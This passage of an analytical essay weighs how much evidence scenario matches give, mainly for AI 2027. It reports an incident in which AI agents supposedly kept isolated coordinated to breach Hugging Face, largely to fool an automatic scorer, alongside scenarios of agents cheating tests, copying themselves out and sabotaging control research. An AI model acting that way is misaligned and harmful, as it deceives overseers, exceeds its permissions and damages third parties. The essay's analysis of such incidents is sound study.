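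Van Koppen and Mackor don't think that accommodation itself makes a scenario less probable, especially if the revised version goes on to make successful predictions. The scenario and the facts are the same whichever came first. In *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that the order matters mainly as a clue to how somebody built a theory. A theorist who has already seen the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits even the noise in them, which someone predicting new data can't do. But if other people can see that the theorist avoided excessive adjustments, a successful prediction is no stronger evidence than a good fit to known data.

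A critic of *AI 2027*'s timeline model, for example, fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Fitting the known points was easy and didn't show which curve was right. Accurately predicting the next ten points would be much better evidence for either curve.

Because the Centre's team stopped updating the content of its scenarios in April 2025, only later events can test them. The team added one ending after DeepSeek released its open models, so that release is not evidence for the ending. Strong Chinese open models in 2026 could be evidence for it, but only weak evidence, because anyone who had followed the news in early 2025 would have expected them.

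### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) called the findings "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible.

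Several very different scenarios had included something like it. In the Centre's slow scenario, "Plateau", agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. In the faster "Diplomacy", an AI system rewrites a test instead of solving the problem, and agents may exploit security flaws to reach a goal. Late in 2027, an agent called Nova copies itself onto outside servers to make money for a user, and its copies coordinate through a shared memory. In *AI 2027*, a system appears to sabotage research its makers need in order to control it.

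AI agents were also well known to cheat on tests before July. Cotra writes that a typical publicly documented case six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. Anyone making forecasts in early 2026 should have assigned a high probability to more cheating, so the cheating alone can't have raised the probability of any scenario by much.

Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company was far more surprising. But a surprising event supports a scenario only if the scenario made it more likely than its rivals did. thezvi writes that readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed such dangers for years, would have dismissed the events as too neat if someone had posted them as fiction. This suggests the people most worried about AI hadn't expected this course of events either. "Diplomacy" probably comes closest, but its breach involves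 a product with millions of users, and the attack alone can't test its main claim, that a crisis leads governments to cooperate.

The agents' motive can help to tell the accounts apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that most of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face wanted to learn more about an automatic scorer so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to get the answers to their tests, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

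The table shows how a reader might use this finding to compare three explanations of the attack. The numbers are made up, and for simplicity the reader assumes that exactly one explanation is right.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of such an attack | Probability after the attack | Chance of this motive | Probability after learning the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seek high scores by any means | 40% | 30% | 46% | 60% | 59% |
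| Agents have lasting goals of their own, such as escaping control | 20% | 30% | 23% | 30% | 15% |
| Agents trained to hack simply went too far in a badly secured test | 40% | 20% | 31% | 40% | 26% |

With these numbers, learning of the attack slightly raises the probability that the agents had lasting goals of their own, and learning the motive then lowers it below its starting value. A reader who knew only about the attack would have changed her estimate in the wrong direction. Different starting estimates would give different results, but she would still need to consider the motive, because the attack was equally likely under the first two explanations.

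Other findings complicate the explanation that the agents were only seeking high scores. Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, and that agents often helped each other without benefiting themselves. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. A defender could reply that training had taught the agents to help any group trying to beat a scorer. That reply is an accommodation, fitted to findings already known, so it needs a new test. For example, it might imply that similar agents would rarely form such groups when nothing is scoring them.

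The finding about motive is also less certain than a confession would be. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the incident lasted about two months. The investigators needed AI to search the huge volume of records, and Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that the investigators relied heavily on a model that had taken part in the hacking, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. A reader who thinks the investigators may have misread the motive can move the three chances in that column closer together, and her final probabilities will then be closer to her starting ones.

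A fuller investigation could reveal more than a longer list of similarities with a story. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If investigators found that the behaviour came from a training method that rewarded high scores however the agents achieved them, that would support the first explanation. Evidence that agents also hid their actions when no score was at stake would support the second.

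Cotra is much more alarmed than the made-up table would suggest. She thinks the attack is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She compares its scale, cooperation and deception with those of earlier incidents, not with a scenario, and thinks another increase of the same size could lead agents to hide inside an AI company for a long time. One jump is weak evidence of a trend. But her argument deserves an answer even from someone who thinks the attack adds little support for *AI 2027*, because an agent that is only trying to get a high score can still do a great deal of harm.

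### Strong matches and missed details

A match is strong evidence for a scenario when the author clearly described the event in advance and the event would have been very unlikely if the scenario were wrong. The event does not have to be likely under the scenario. An event with a 20% chance if the scenario is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong has a likelihood ratio of 20, while an event with chances of 95% and 50% has a ratio of only 1.9.

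The failed training run in "Plateau" could be strong evidence for that story. Suppose a leading developer uses five times as much computing power as anyone before it and gets a model that is hardly better. If this had a 60% chance of happening in a future of stagnation and a 5% chance otherwise, it would be 12 times as likely under stagnation. Coding agents becoming routine by mid-2026 was also part of the story, but it fitted so many other futures that it was much weaker evidence.

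If an event does not happen, the likelihood ratio is the chance of it not happening if the scenario is true, divided by the chance of it not happening if the scenario is false. The table shows how this changes the probability of a scenario that starts at 10%.

| Chance of the event if the scenario is right | Chance if it is wrong | Scenario's probability if the event happens | Scenario's probability if it does not |
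|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 4% | 12.2% | 9.9% |

Most of the details in a story are like the event in the last row. Even if the rest of *AI 2027* were right, its protest in Washington could easily be larger, later or in another city, so we would learn almost nothing from its absence about whether AI can automate research.

In the Dutch case, witnesses reported seeing the couple in their car at a time when the husband said they were walking. If the witnesses were right, that part of his account was false. That was a reason to doubt his honesty, but it didn't rule out a killer in the bushes.

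As the first row shows, when an event is almost certain under a scenario, its happening supports the scenario only a little, but its failure to happen counts heavily against it. "Take-off" could still be broadly right without its Chinese open models or its arguments in Brussels. It would be wrong if AI agents took over most of the work in AI research and progress was no faster several years later, because everything else in the story depends on that acceleration.

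## Older scenarios compared with what happened

The best-known AI scenarios are less than two years old, so nobody can yet check whether their endings match what happens. Researchers have compared some older scenarios on other subjects with years or decades of later data. Those scenarios often matched the data well, but mostly over a period for which competing scenarios described much the same thing.

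### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote it for an international think tank called the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, simulates how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect each other worldwide. They set it up to reproduce the trends of 1900 to 1970, then ran it to 2100 under a dozen sets of assumptions. Later comparisons concentrated on three of these runs:

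- **Standard run.** Society carries on as it did from 1900 to 1970. The economy collapses in the first half of the 21st century, and population then falls.
- **Comprehensive technology.** Resources are practically unlimited, farm yields double, and industry recycles 75% of its materials and cuts pollution to a quarter of its 1970 rate. Collapse comes later in the century.
- **Stabilised world.** People also choose to have two children and to consume fewer goods. There is no collapse.

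The standard run ends in collapse because extracting resources takes a growing share of capital. The model assigns 5% of the world's capital to extraction until about half of the resources are gone, but 50% when only 30% of the resources remain. Industry can then no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output per head falls steeply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030.

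*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the three runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The table shows how far each run was above or below the data in 2000.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
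| Services per head | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Food per head | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per head | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

Some entries are ranges because Turner used more than one set of data. He also calculated a typical error for the whole period by squaring the gap between run and data at five-year intervals, averaging the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the average of the data. For the standard run, this error was below 20% for everything except the death rate. The other two runs did clearly worse.

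Nobody could have fitted the model to data that did not exist yet, so this is a real success. But the other two runs failed largely because the world did not take the measures they assume. For example, a run that assumes farm yields will double will overestimate food supply if they don't. Their failure is not evidence that an economy without those measures will collapse.

In every run in the book, the economy was still growing in 2000, so all of Turner's data came from before the standard run's downturn. Contrary to a popular criticism, the book therefore did not predict a collapse by 2000, and the absence of one by then was not evidence against it.

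The standard run also did badly on resources, the variable that causes its collapse. In 2000 its resources were shrinking between 1.8 and 5 times as fast as Turner estimated real resources were. Even on his lower estimate of the world's fuel, extending the trend would delay the rise in extraction costs until about 2030.

Turner argued that the model's parts are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would have spoiled the results for others. This is reasonable, but errors can cancel out. The standard run got population exactly right in 2000 because its birth and death rates were both too high. Turner acknowledged that full confirmation would require either an actual collapse or independent evidence for the model's thresholds.

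Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. He now had forty years of data, but still none from after 2015, and his figures for industrial output stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. He wrote that the agreement was "not a complete validation", but other accounts were less careful. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* reported that his research supported the book's conclusions and that the world was on track for disaster. The University of Melbourne's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, a summary of the 2014 paper, told readers to expect the early stages of collapse soon.

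In *Is global collapse imminent?*, the economist John Quiggin (2014) noted that the paper gave a date readers could check, 2015, and called it "a pretty big call", since it was less than four months away. Industrial output per head did not decline sharply that year. The world's death rate did rise in 2020, as in the standard run, but a pandemic caused the rise, not failing food supplies and health services, and the rate had fallen back by 2023.

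Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) used a 2004 version of the model and ten variables, adding human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint. It also tested a fourth run, the standard run with twice the resources, in which the economy survives the resource shortage but later collapses from pollution. The standard run was no longer one of the two best fits, which were the run with double resources and an updated version of comprehensive technology. In the latter, growth stops and some decline follows, but society does not collapse.

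Almost fifty years on, two runs fitted the data best, and only one of them ends in collapse. In both, growth stops in the decade or so after Herrington's study, so her data could not show which was right. The stabilised world fitted worst, but it was often only slightly further from the data. In this version its new policies began in 2002, so they had less than twenty years to make a difference.

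### Emissions and the highest pathway

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, the highest of the four emission pathways they used for the IPCC's 2013 report. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The four pathways came after the scenarios for which Schneider had wanted probabilities.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that RCP8.5 came within 1% of the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020. They also considered it the best match for emissions up to 2050 under existing and announced policies, and therefore useful for studying climate risk over the next few decades.

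The next closest pathway was RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, at 7.4% below the actual total. By 2100, fossil-fuel emissions are more than three times their 2005 level in RCP8.5 and slightly below zero in RCP2.6. Because the two pathways that ranked first and second lead to such different emissions in 2100, the comparison does little to show which future to expect.

The 1% match also came partly from errors that cancelled out. RCP8.5 had somewhat higher emissions from fossil fuels than the world produced, and lower emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use. Warming so far depends on total emissions, but fossil fuels matter much more for the rest of the century, and RCP8.5's fossil fuel emissions were already too high.

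Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that people were wrong to treat RCP8.5 as business as usual. The scenario assumes that coal use grows about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of the recoverable supply. They later replied to Schwalm and colleagues that a match with past emissions does not make RCP8.5 a likely path to 2100. They have the better argument about 2100, because RCP8.5 is extreme in how much it assumes coal use will grow after 2020.

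Turner cited 2007 research that found emissions were rising faster than in the IPCC's scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2010) responded to such comparisons in *What do near-term observations tell us about long-term developments in greenhouse gas emissions?* They used historical data to show that short-term trends are very poor indicators of long-term ones. A recession or a building boom can change emissions for a few years, but population, technology and the choice of fuels shape them over decades. Fossil-fuel emissions grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s, but by less than 1% a year over the following decade.

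In 2025, fossil-fuel emissions were about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figure for that year is roughly 46 billion in RCP8.5 and about 38 billion in RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. In RCP4.5, emissions peak around 2040 and then fall by more than half. Whether actual emissions do the same depends on decisions that governments have not yet made, so the match in 2025 doesn't make RCP4.5 a forecast for 2100.

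### "Lock Step" and the pandemic

In 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Global Business Network published four scenarios about technology and international development. One of them, "Lock Step", begins with a pandemic, after which governments take much tighter control of their citizens. After 2020 many people shared it online as a prediction of COVID-19, and some as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic.

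| In "Lock Step" | What happened | Did specialists expect it by 2010? |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza from wild geese, in 2012 | A coronavirus, in late 2019 | They expected a pandemic, most likely of influenza |
| 8 million deaths in seven months, mostly healthy young adults | About 7 million reported deaths over several years and probably at least twice as many in reality, mostly older people | They knew both patterns from earlier pandemics |
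| Travel stops, supply chains break, shops and offices stand empty | Largely the same | Yes, from pandemic plans and studies of economic costs |
| Compulsory masks and temperature checks | The same in many countries | Yes, parts of Asia had used both against SARS in 2003 |
| China's strict quarantine and closed borders save lives | Similar until China gave up the policy in December 2022 | Partly, as China had quarantined many people during SARS |
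| Governments keep their new powers and extend them | Most countries had lifted their restrictions by 2023 | No, this was the scenario's own claim |

Nearly everything that matched was common knowledge among specialists. "Lock Step" calls its outbreak "the pandemic that the world had been anticipating for years". Influenza pandemics had started in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, on average about 30 years apart. If pandemics come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more between 2010 and 2030 was about 50%, so by Bayes' rule the arrival of a pandemic could at most double the probability of "Lock Step".

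Someone who prepared for "Lock Step" would have been well prepared for 2020 but wrong about 2024, because the scenario's distinctive claim was that the emergency powers would last. In the scenario, citizens accept them for more than a decade and begin to resist only around 2025. In reality, protests against restrictions started within months, and most governments withdrew the measures within three years.

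The choice of scenario also affects how accurate the set looks. In "Hack Attack", which comes from the same set as "Lock Step", a bomb at the 2012 Olympics kills 13,000 people. That didn't happen, and nobody shares the scenario as a prophecy, so people who see only "Lock Step" don't learn that another scenario in the set was wrong.

### A program tested on the past

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene, their program for generating sequences of events, by starting it from the situation on 1 January 2021. Across its eight scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs among its six countries go to war at least once. In reality, three pairs had fought by 1 January 2026, all of them among those five.

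A random choice of five pairs out of 15 would include all three wars about 2% of the time (66 of 3,003 possible choices). But someone who followed the news wouldn't choose at random, and Polyscene's own starting data, which came from a week of news coverage and tables of sanctions and alliances, already separated the dangerous pairs from the rest.

| Pair | Relations on 1 January 2021 | Sanctions | At war in Polyscene's scenarios | At war by 2026 |
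|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–US | Hostile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | Hostile | No | Yes | No |
| Russia–Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia–US | Tense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia–Israel | Tense | No | No | No |
| China–US | Tense | No | No | No |
| The other eight | Neutral | No | No | No |

An analyst could have picked the three hostile pairs and drawn two of the four tense ones at random. Her list would have included all three wars 50% of the time, compared with 2% for five pairs chosen entirely at random. A slightly better rule, "hostile, or tense with sanctions", gives the same five pairs as Polyscene. She could therefore have produced that list without simulating any events, although such a rule is easy to find once the answer is known, and she might not have used it in 2021.

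Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the model after the wars. They tried to limit the benefit of hindsight by using news from before the starting date, setting the hostility thresholds from weeks in 2020, and taking their event types from a much older standard catalogue. But they chose the six countries in 2026, and including Ukraine, Israel and Iran made it easier to find the wars of 2021 to 2025. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025, but the test could not count this as a miss because neither country was in the model. Abdelwahed and colleagues fairly describe the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

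The looser definition of war used to judge the results helped too. At the start, Polyscene counts a pair as fighting only if a week of news reports shows each side using force at least 280 times. To judge the results, the researchers counted any case in which each side struck the other's forces or territory. The three days in June 2025 when the United States and Iran attacked each other therefore counted as a war.

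The stories behind the correct pairs were less accurate. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in reality the United States struck first. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, but Iran supplied Russia with drones. All three wars were under way for a few days in June 2025, and none of the eight scenarios has that combination. A planner using the scenarios to decide which trade routes to insure would have looked at the right countries but should not have relied on the details.

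The shipping scenarios did less well. They contained 12 outcomes across four routes, and the researchers count three as having happened. The researchers exclude a fourth, the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set the program's thresholds. The Suez scenarios also missed production stoppages, the result that would have mattered most to a manufacturer. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because ships were avoiding the Red Sea, but in Polyscene a stoppage requires more than the five events allowed.

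### What a simpler method would have achieved

Each of these matches looks less impressive when compared with a simple alternative. World population grew by about 22% in the 1960s, and assuming the same growth in each of the next three decades would have given a figure for 2000 that was about 10% too high. The standard run was more accurate, but this crude guess would still have passed Turner's test, which allowed an error of 20%. Fossil-fuel emissions grew by roughly 2% a year from 1970 to 2005. Continuing that rate would have given a total for the next 15 years within about 2% of the real one, without any assumption about coal use in 2100. For "Lock Step" and Polyscene, the simple alternatives are the dates of past pandemics and a list of hostile countries, respectively.

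A scenario deserves more credit when it departs from the simple method and turns out to be right. The standard run departed from the trend by projecting a downturn in 2015, which did not happen. RCP8.5 had coal use growing much faster than the trend, and by 2025 its emissions were well above actual emissions. "Lock Step" went beyond the history of pandemics by having emergency powers last, but most governments gave theirs up. Polyscene did better. It left out two of the seven hostile or tense pairs, and both stayed at peace. But four of the seven did, so leaving out two at random would have had about a 29% chance of the same result.

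## How published AI scenarios have been graded

The AI Futures Project has publicly graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. In February, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's speed and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In August, the project raised the 65% figure to between 70% and 90%. Both grades depend heavily on what the project chose to measure and how it averaged the results.

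### The pace multiplier

The project gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed predicted in the scenario. A multiplier of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means it is half as fast as predicted.

Company valuations are a simple example. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario predicted that its valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but this happened in October. The increase took about six months instead of two or three, and the project put the multiplier at 44%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

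A few months later, the grade for valuations had changed completely. Lifland wrote in the comments on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, that valuations were now about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. He trusted prices on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. A reader who preferred official figures put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. Official valuations change mainly when a company raises money, so this multiplier can jump within a month even if AI progress is steady.

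### How the choices move the score

The February grading covers 15 measurable predictions, seven of them about computing power. The project averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the computing power predictions then count for more and computing power grew mostly on schedule.

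The project prefers the lower figures because it doesn't want the amount of computing power to dominate the grade. It is much less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much there will be. This is a good reason, and the choice lowered the project's own score, which counts in its favour. But a supporter could still quote 84% and a critic 58% from the same 15 results.

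The grade for coding ability depends on which version of the prediction the grader uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the speed in a typical run of the project's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph the project shared at the time showed a faster curve because of an error, and the time horizon grew at 66% of that speed. The first figure is more useful for judging whether the team understood the trend, and the second for judging whether readers could rely on what it published.

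The same difficulty will return at the end of 2026. By then, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks in the old model's typical run, and about a year on a curve that the team drew by hand for its newer model. METR's figure for the Mythos preview in May was 3.1 hours. From there, the horizon would have to double more than five times to reach three working weeks and more than nine times to reach a year.

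The project gave its lowest grade, 17%, to the research speedup, meaning how much AI tools accelerate software research at AI companies. In *Is AI 2027 coming true?*, Newman pointed out this low score and called the speedup the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because the team had since decided that, in April 2025, it overestimated how much AI tools were already helping.

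A made-up example shows how much the choice of starting level matters. Suppose the story had AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 22% at the time of grading, and the team now thinks the true figures were 2% and 12%. The story's speedup rose by twelve points. The actual speedup rose by two points if measured from the story's starting level, a multiplier of 17%, or by ten points if measured from the corrected one, a multiplier of 83%. Kokotajlo is therefore right that 17% doesn't mean progress was only 17% as fast as the team expected. But the lower multiplier does reflect a real error, because the story's starting level was too high, and a company that starts from a lower level will reach full automation later even if the speedup grows as fast as in the story.

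Nobody can measure the research speedup directly, and Lifland calls the team's figure an educated guess. In a randomised trial, METR found that open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast on average. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. Because these estimates differ so much, a single percentage for the pace of this measure is falsely precise.

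### SWE-bench Verified

The clearest miss in the February grading was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI has to fix real problems in open-source software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the highest score the project could find was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. *AI 2027* was therefore off by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5.

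An outside reader had graded the same prediction much more kindly. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded in October that the predictions for August had come true in September, so they were late by "weeks, not months". For SWE-bench Verified, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% from late September. A commenter objected that, to get this score, the model made several attempts in parallel and a second model chose between them.

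The table compares three ways of scoring the item, with "mid-2025" taken to mean the end of August. The first two rows are arithmetic on the project's figures, and the last follows the commenter's calculation.

| Scores used | Gain in the story | Actual gain | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without parallel attempts, to August 2025 | 13 points in 5 months | 2.5 points in 5 months | 19% |
| Without parallel attempts, to December 2025 | 13 points in 5 months | 9 points in 9 months | 38% |
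| With parallel attempts, to September 2025 | 15 points in 5 months | 12 points in 6 months | 67% |

"Weeks, not months" and a multiplier of 67% can describe the same result, because the forecast covered only five months and a one-month delay is a large part of that. If everything else in the scenario fell behind in the same proportion, events due in early 2027 would come most of a year late.

The benchmark was also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, just below the 85% in the story. Models could still score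 higher by guessing what a faulty test would accept, or because they had seen the answers in training, which OpenAI found had happened.

So the miss on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence of slow progress than the 19% figure suggests. It is still a miss, because the writers chose the benchmark and predicted a score on it. Forecasters in a separate survey also predicted too high a score. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%.

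### The August revision

Before grading again in August, the AI Futures Project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because it considered them old. It also left out the computing budget of the story's leading Chinese company because it lacked data, and graded the research speedup from public AI systems separately from the speedup from internal ones.

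Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is progressing now, but less sense for measuring how accurate the scenario has been, because it excludes SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses. Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may come from the change in which predictions are counted. Some of it is probably real, since Kokotajlo reported in the spring that the revenue of the leading AI companies had moved ahead of the scenario's predictions.

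The largest error in August was about how prominent AI is in the public's mind. The survey the project had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The project thinks AI has clearly become more prominent, and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, but graders tend to look for faults in a measure when the result disappoints them. No one has shown the same interest in whether revenue is a good measure of AI's abilities when revenue is ahead of schedule.

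Among the qualitative predictions, the project thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. It considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because it had seen no sign of China nationalising its AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain has also secured itself by then against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, a standard that the project doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic has met.

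Some verdicts are open to interpretation. In the story, the best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, and the project calls this "basically right". To support this, one version of its August post gives an estimated gap of about seven months, and another gives about four. Either might be close enough, but the project never specified how large an error would count as a miss.

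### From a pace to a date

The project uses the multiplier to correct the story's dates. *AI 2027* starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, and has AI automating coding at about the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. Dividing that interval by the multiplier *m* gives a new date:

2025.25 + 1.75 / *m*

The same formula works for the arrival of superintelligence, which happens in the story at the end of 2027, or 2.75 years after the start. The table shows the results for several of the published multipliers.

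| Multiplier | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% (median of the 15 predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% (used in August) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% (used in February) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% (lowest average by category) | April 2028 | December 2029 |

In February, the project also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and of the number of human researchers. With that adjustment, it estimated that the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The August calculation uses only the formula, without this adjustment.

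Kokotajlo argues that the method is a useful check on his other forecasts. He writes a concrete account of how he thinks the future will go, waits, and then looks at whether events are "roughly on track" or going in another direction altogether. If they are on track, he estimates how fast they are moving and adjusts his dates. The method uses evidence from many areas, including some that no timelines model covers. It also gives him a reason to abandon a story that has gone badly wrong.

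He was struck that the result agreed with three other methods, which extrapolate coding speedups, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate sources would be, because the multiplier is an average that includes research speedups, revenue and time horizons, and the same small team chose many of the inputs to all four methods. The project acknowledges that it may have been biased towards confirming its existing views when it chose its estimates, though it tried not to look at the results first.

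Stretching the dates also assumes that the scenario is right about causes. The formula assumes that automated coding will lead to superintelligence and estimates only the date. Turner could likewise have given the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* a multiplier close to 100% for population in 2000, but its economic downturn did not arrive in 2015.

Even if the causes are right, the later stages need not slow down by the same proportion as the early ones. Suppose getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take ten years of ordinary research, and the scenario allows one year because it assumes AI makes research ten times faster. If AI makes research only three times faster, this stage will take more than three years. Stretching the timeline to match progress at 65% of the predicted pace would allow only about a year and a half. The pace of benchmarks and revenue in 2025 is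 weak evidence of which speedup is right.

Several readers also separated the early predictions in *AI 2027* from the later leap in what AI can do. One commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one where things continue much as before until early 2027 and another where AI suddenly takes over most office work. A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* had no serious objection to the scenario's technical predictions for the period before 2027, and disagreed only with the part where an AI system begins to do AI research without needing people. If someone who rejects the leap also expected the events of 2025, those events have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and give little reason to favour either view.

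Newman wrote that the two sides' predictions do not diverge until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that this would mean no earlier evidence could favour either side, and Newman changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects plenty of evidence before then, but worries that people will not change their minds because none of it will be obvious. His team is also cautious about its own method, and thinks that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be highly confident about whether the leap will begin in 2027.

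### Gradings by other people

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027* and two other well-known scenarios. *Situational Awareness* is a long essay from June 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *What 2026 Looks Like* is a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

| Scenario | Who graded it | How the grader chose the claims | Result | Could not yet grade |
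|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, in April 2026 | A specialist in adopting AI, from Hamburg, with no link to the project | Extracted 53 predictions from the text | 27 confirmed, ahead or on track; 4 behind | 9, plus 13 with early signs only |
| *Situational Awareness*, in mid-2026 | The owner of a website that tracks the essay | Picked 8 major predictions | 3 on track, 1 wrong | 4 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2025 | Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* | Made no list | A favourable overall impression | Did not count |

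The tracker of 53 predictions gives each one its own page, with the original wording, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and the owner approves each change. Overall, 51% of the predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure rises to 61% without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87% if the 13 with only early signs are also left out. The owner built the tracker partly to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, but chose the lowest of these percentages as the headline result.

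The tracker shows some dangers arriving ahead of schedule, while most predictions about AI's abilities are late. Anthropic reported that its Mythos preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software without human help. The tracker's owner matches this to a system that appears in *AI 2027* in early 2027, so it came about a year early. Finding security flaws is an ability too, so the result may only mean that AI improved faster at hacking than at other things. Still, no single multiplier can correct the scenario's dates, because stretching them all to fit the late predictions would also push back the hacking, which has already happened.

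The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* rates as on track its predictions of growth in AI abilities and effective computing power, and of a surge in investment. The one clear miss is the prediction that open models would fade while trade secrets gave American companies a lasting lead. By the scorecard's estimate, the best open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were three to six months behind the leading closed models by mid-2026. The other four predictions, including AGI by 2027 and a government AI project, were still open or too early to judge.

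Readers of Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), an earlier evaluation of the essay, seemed to dispute the verdict on open models most. One critic of the scorecard replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly expected closed models to keep their advantage. The scorecard's owner conceded that "open models will fade" and "closed models will keep a lasting advantage" are different claims, and that only the first had clearly failed. When a passage is ambiguous, the owner grades it as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024. This is sensible because an author can usually find a safer interpretation afterwards.

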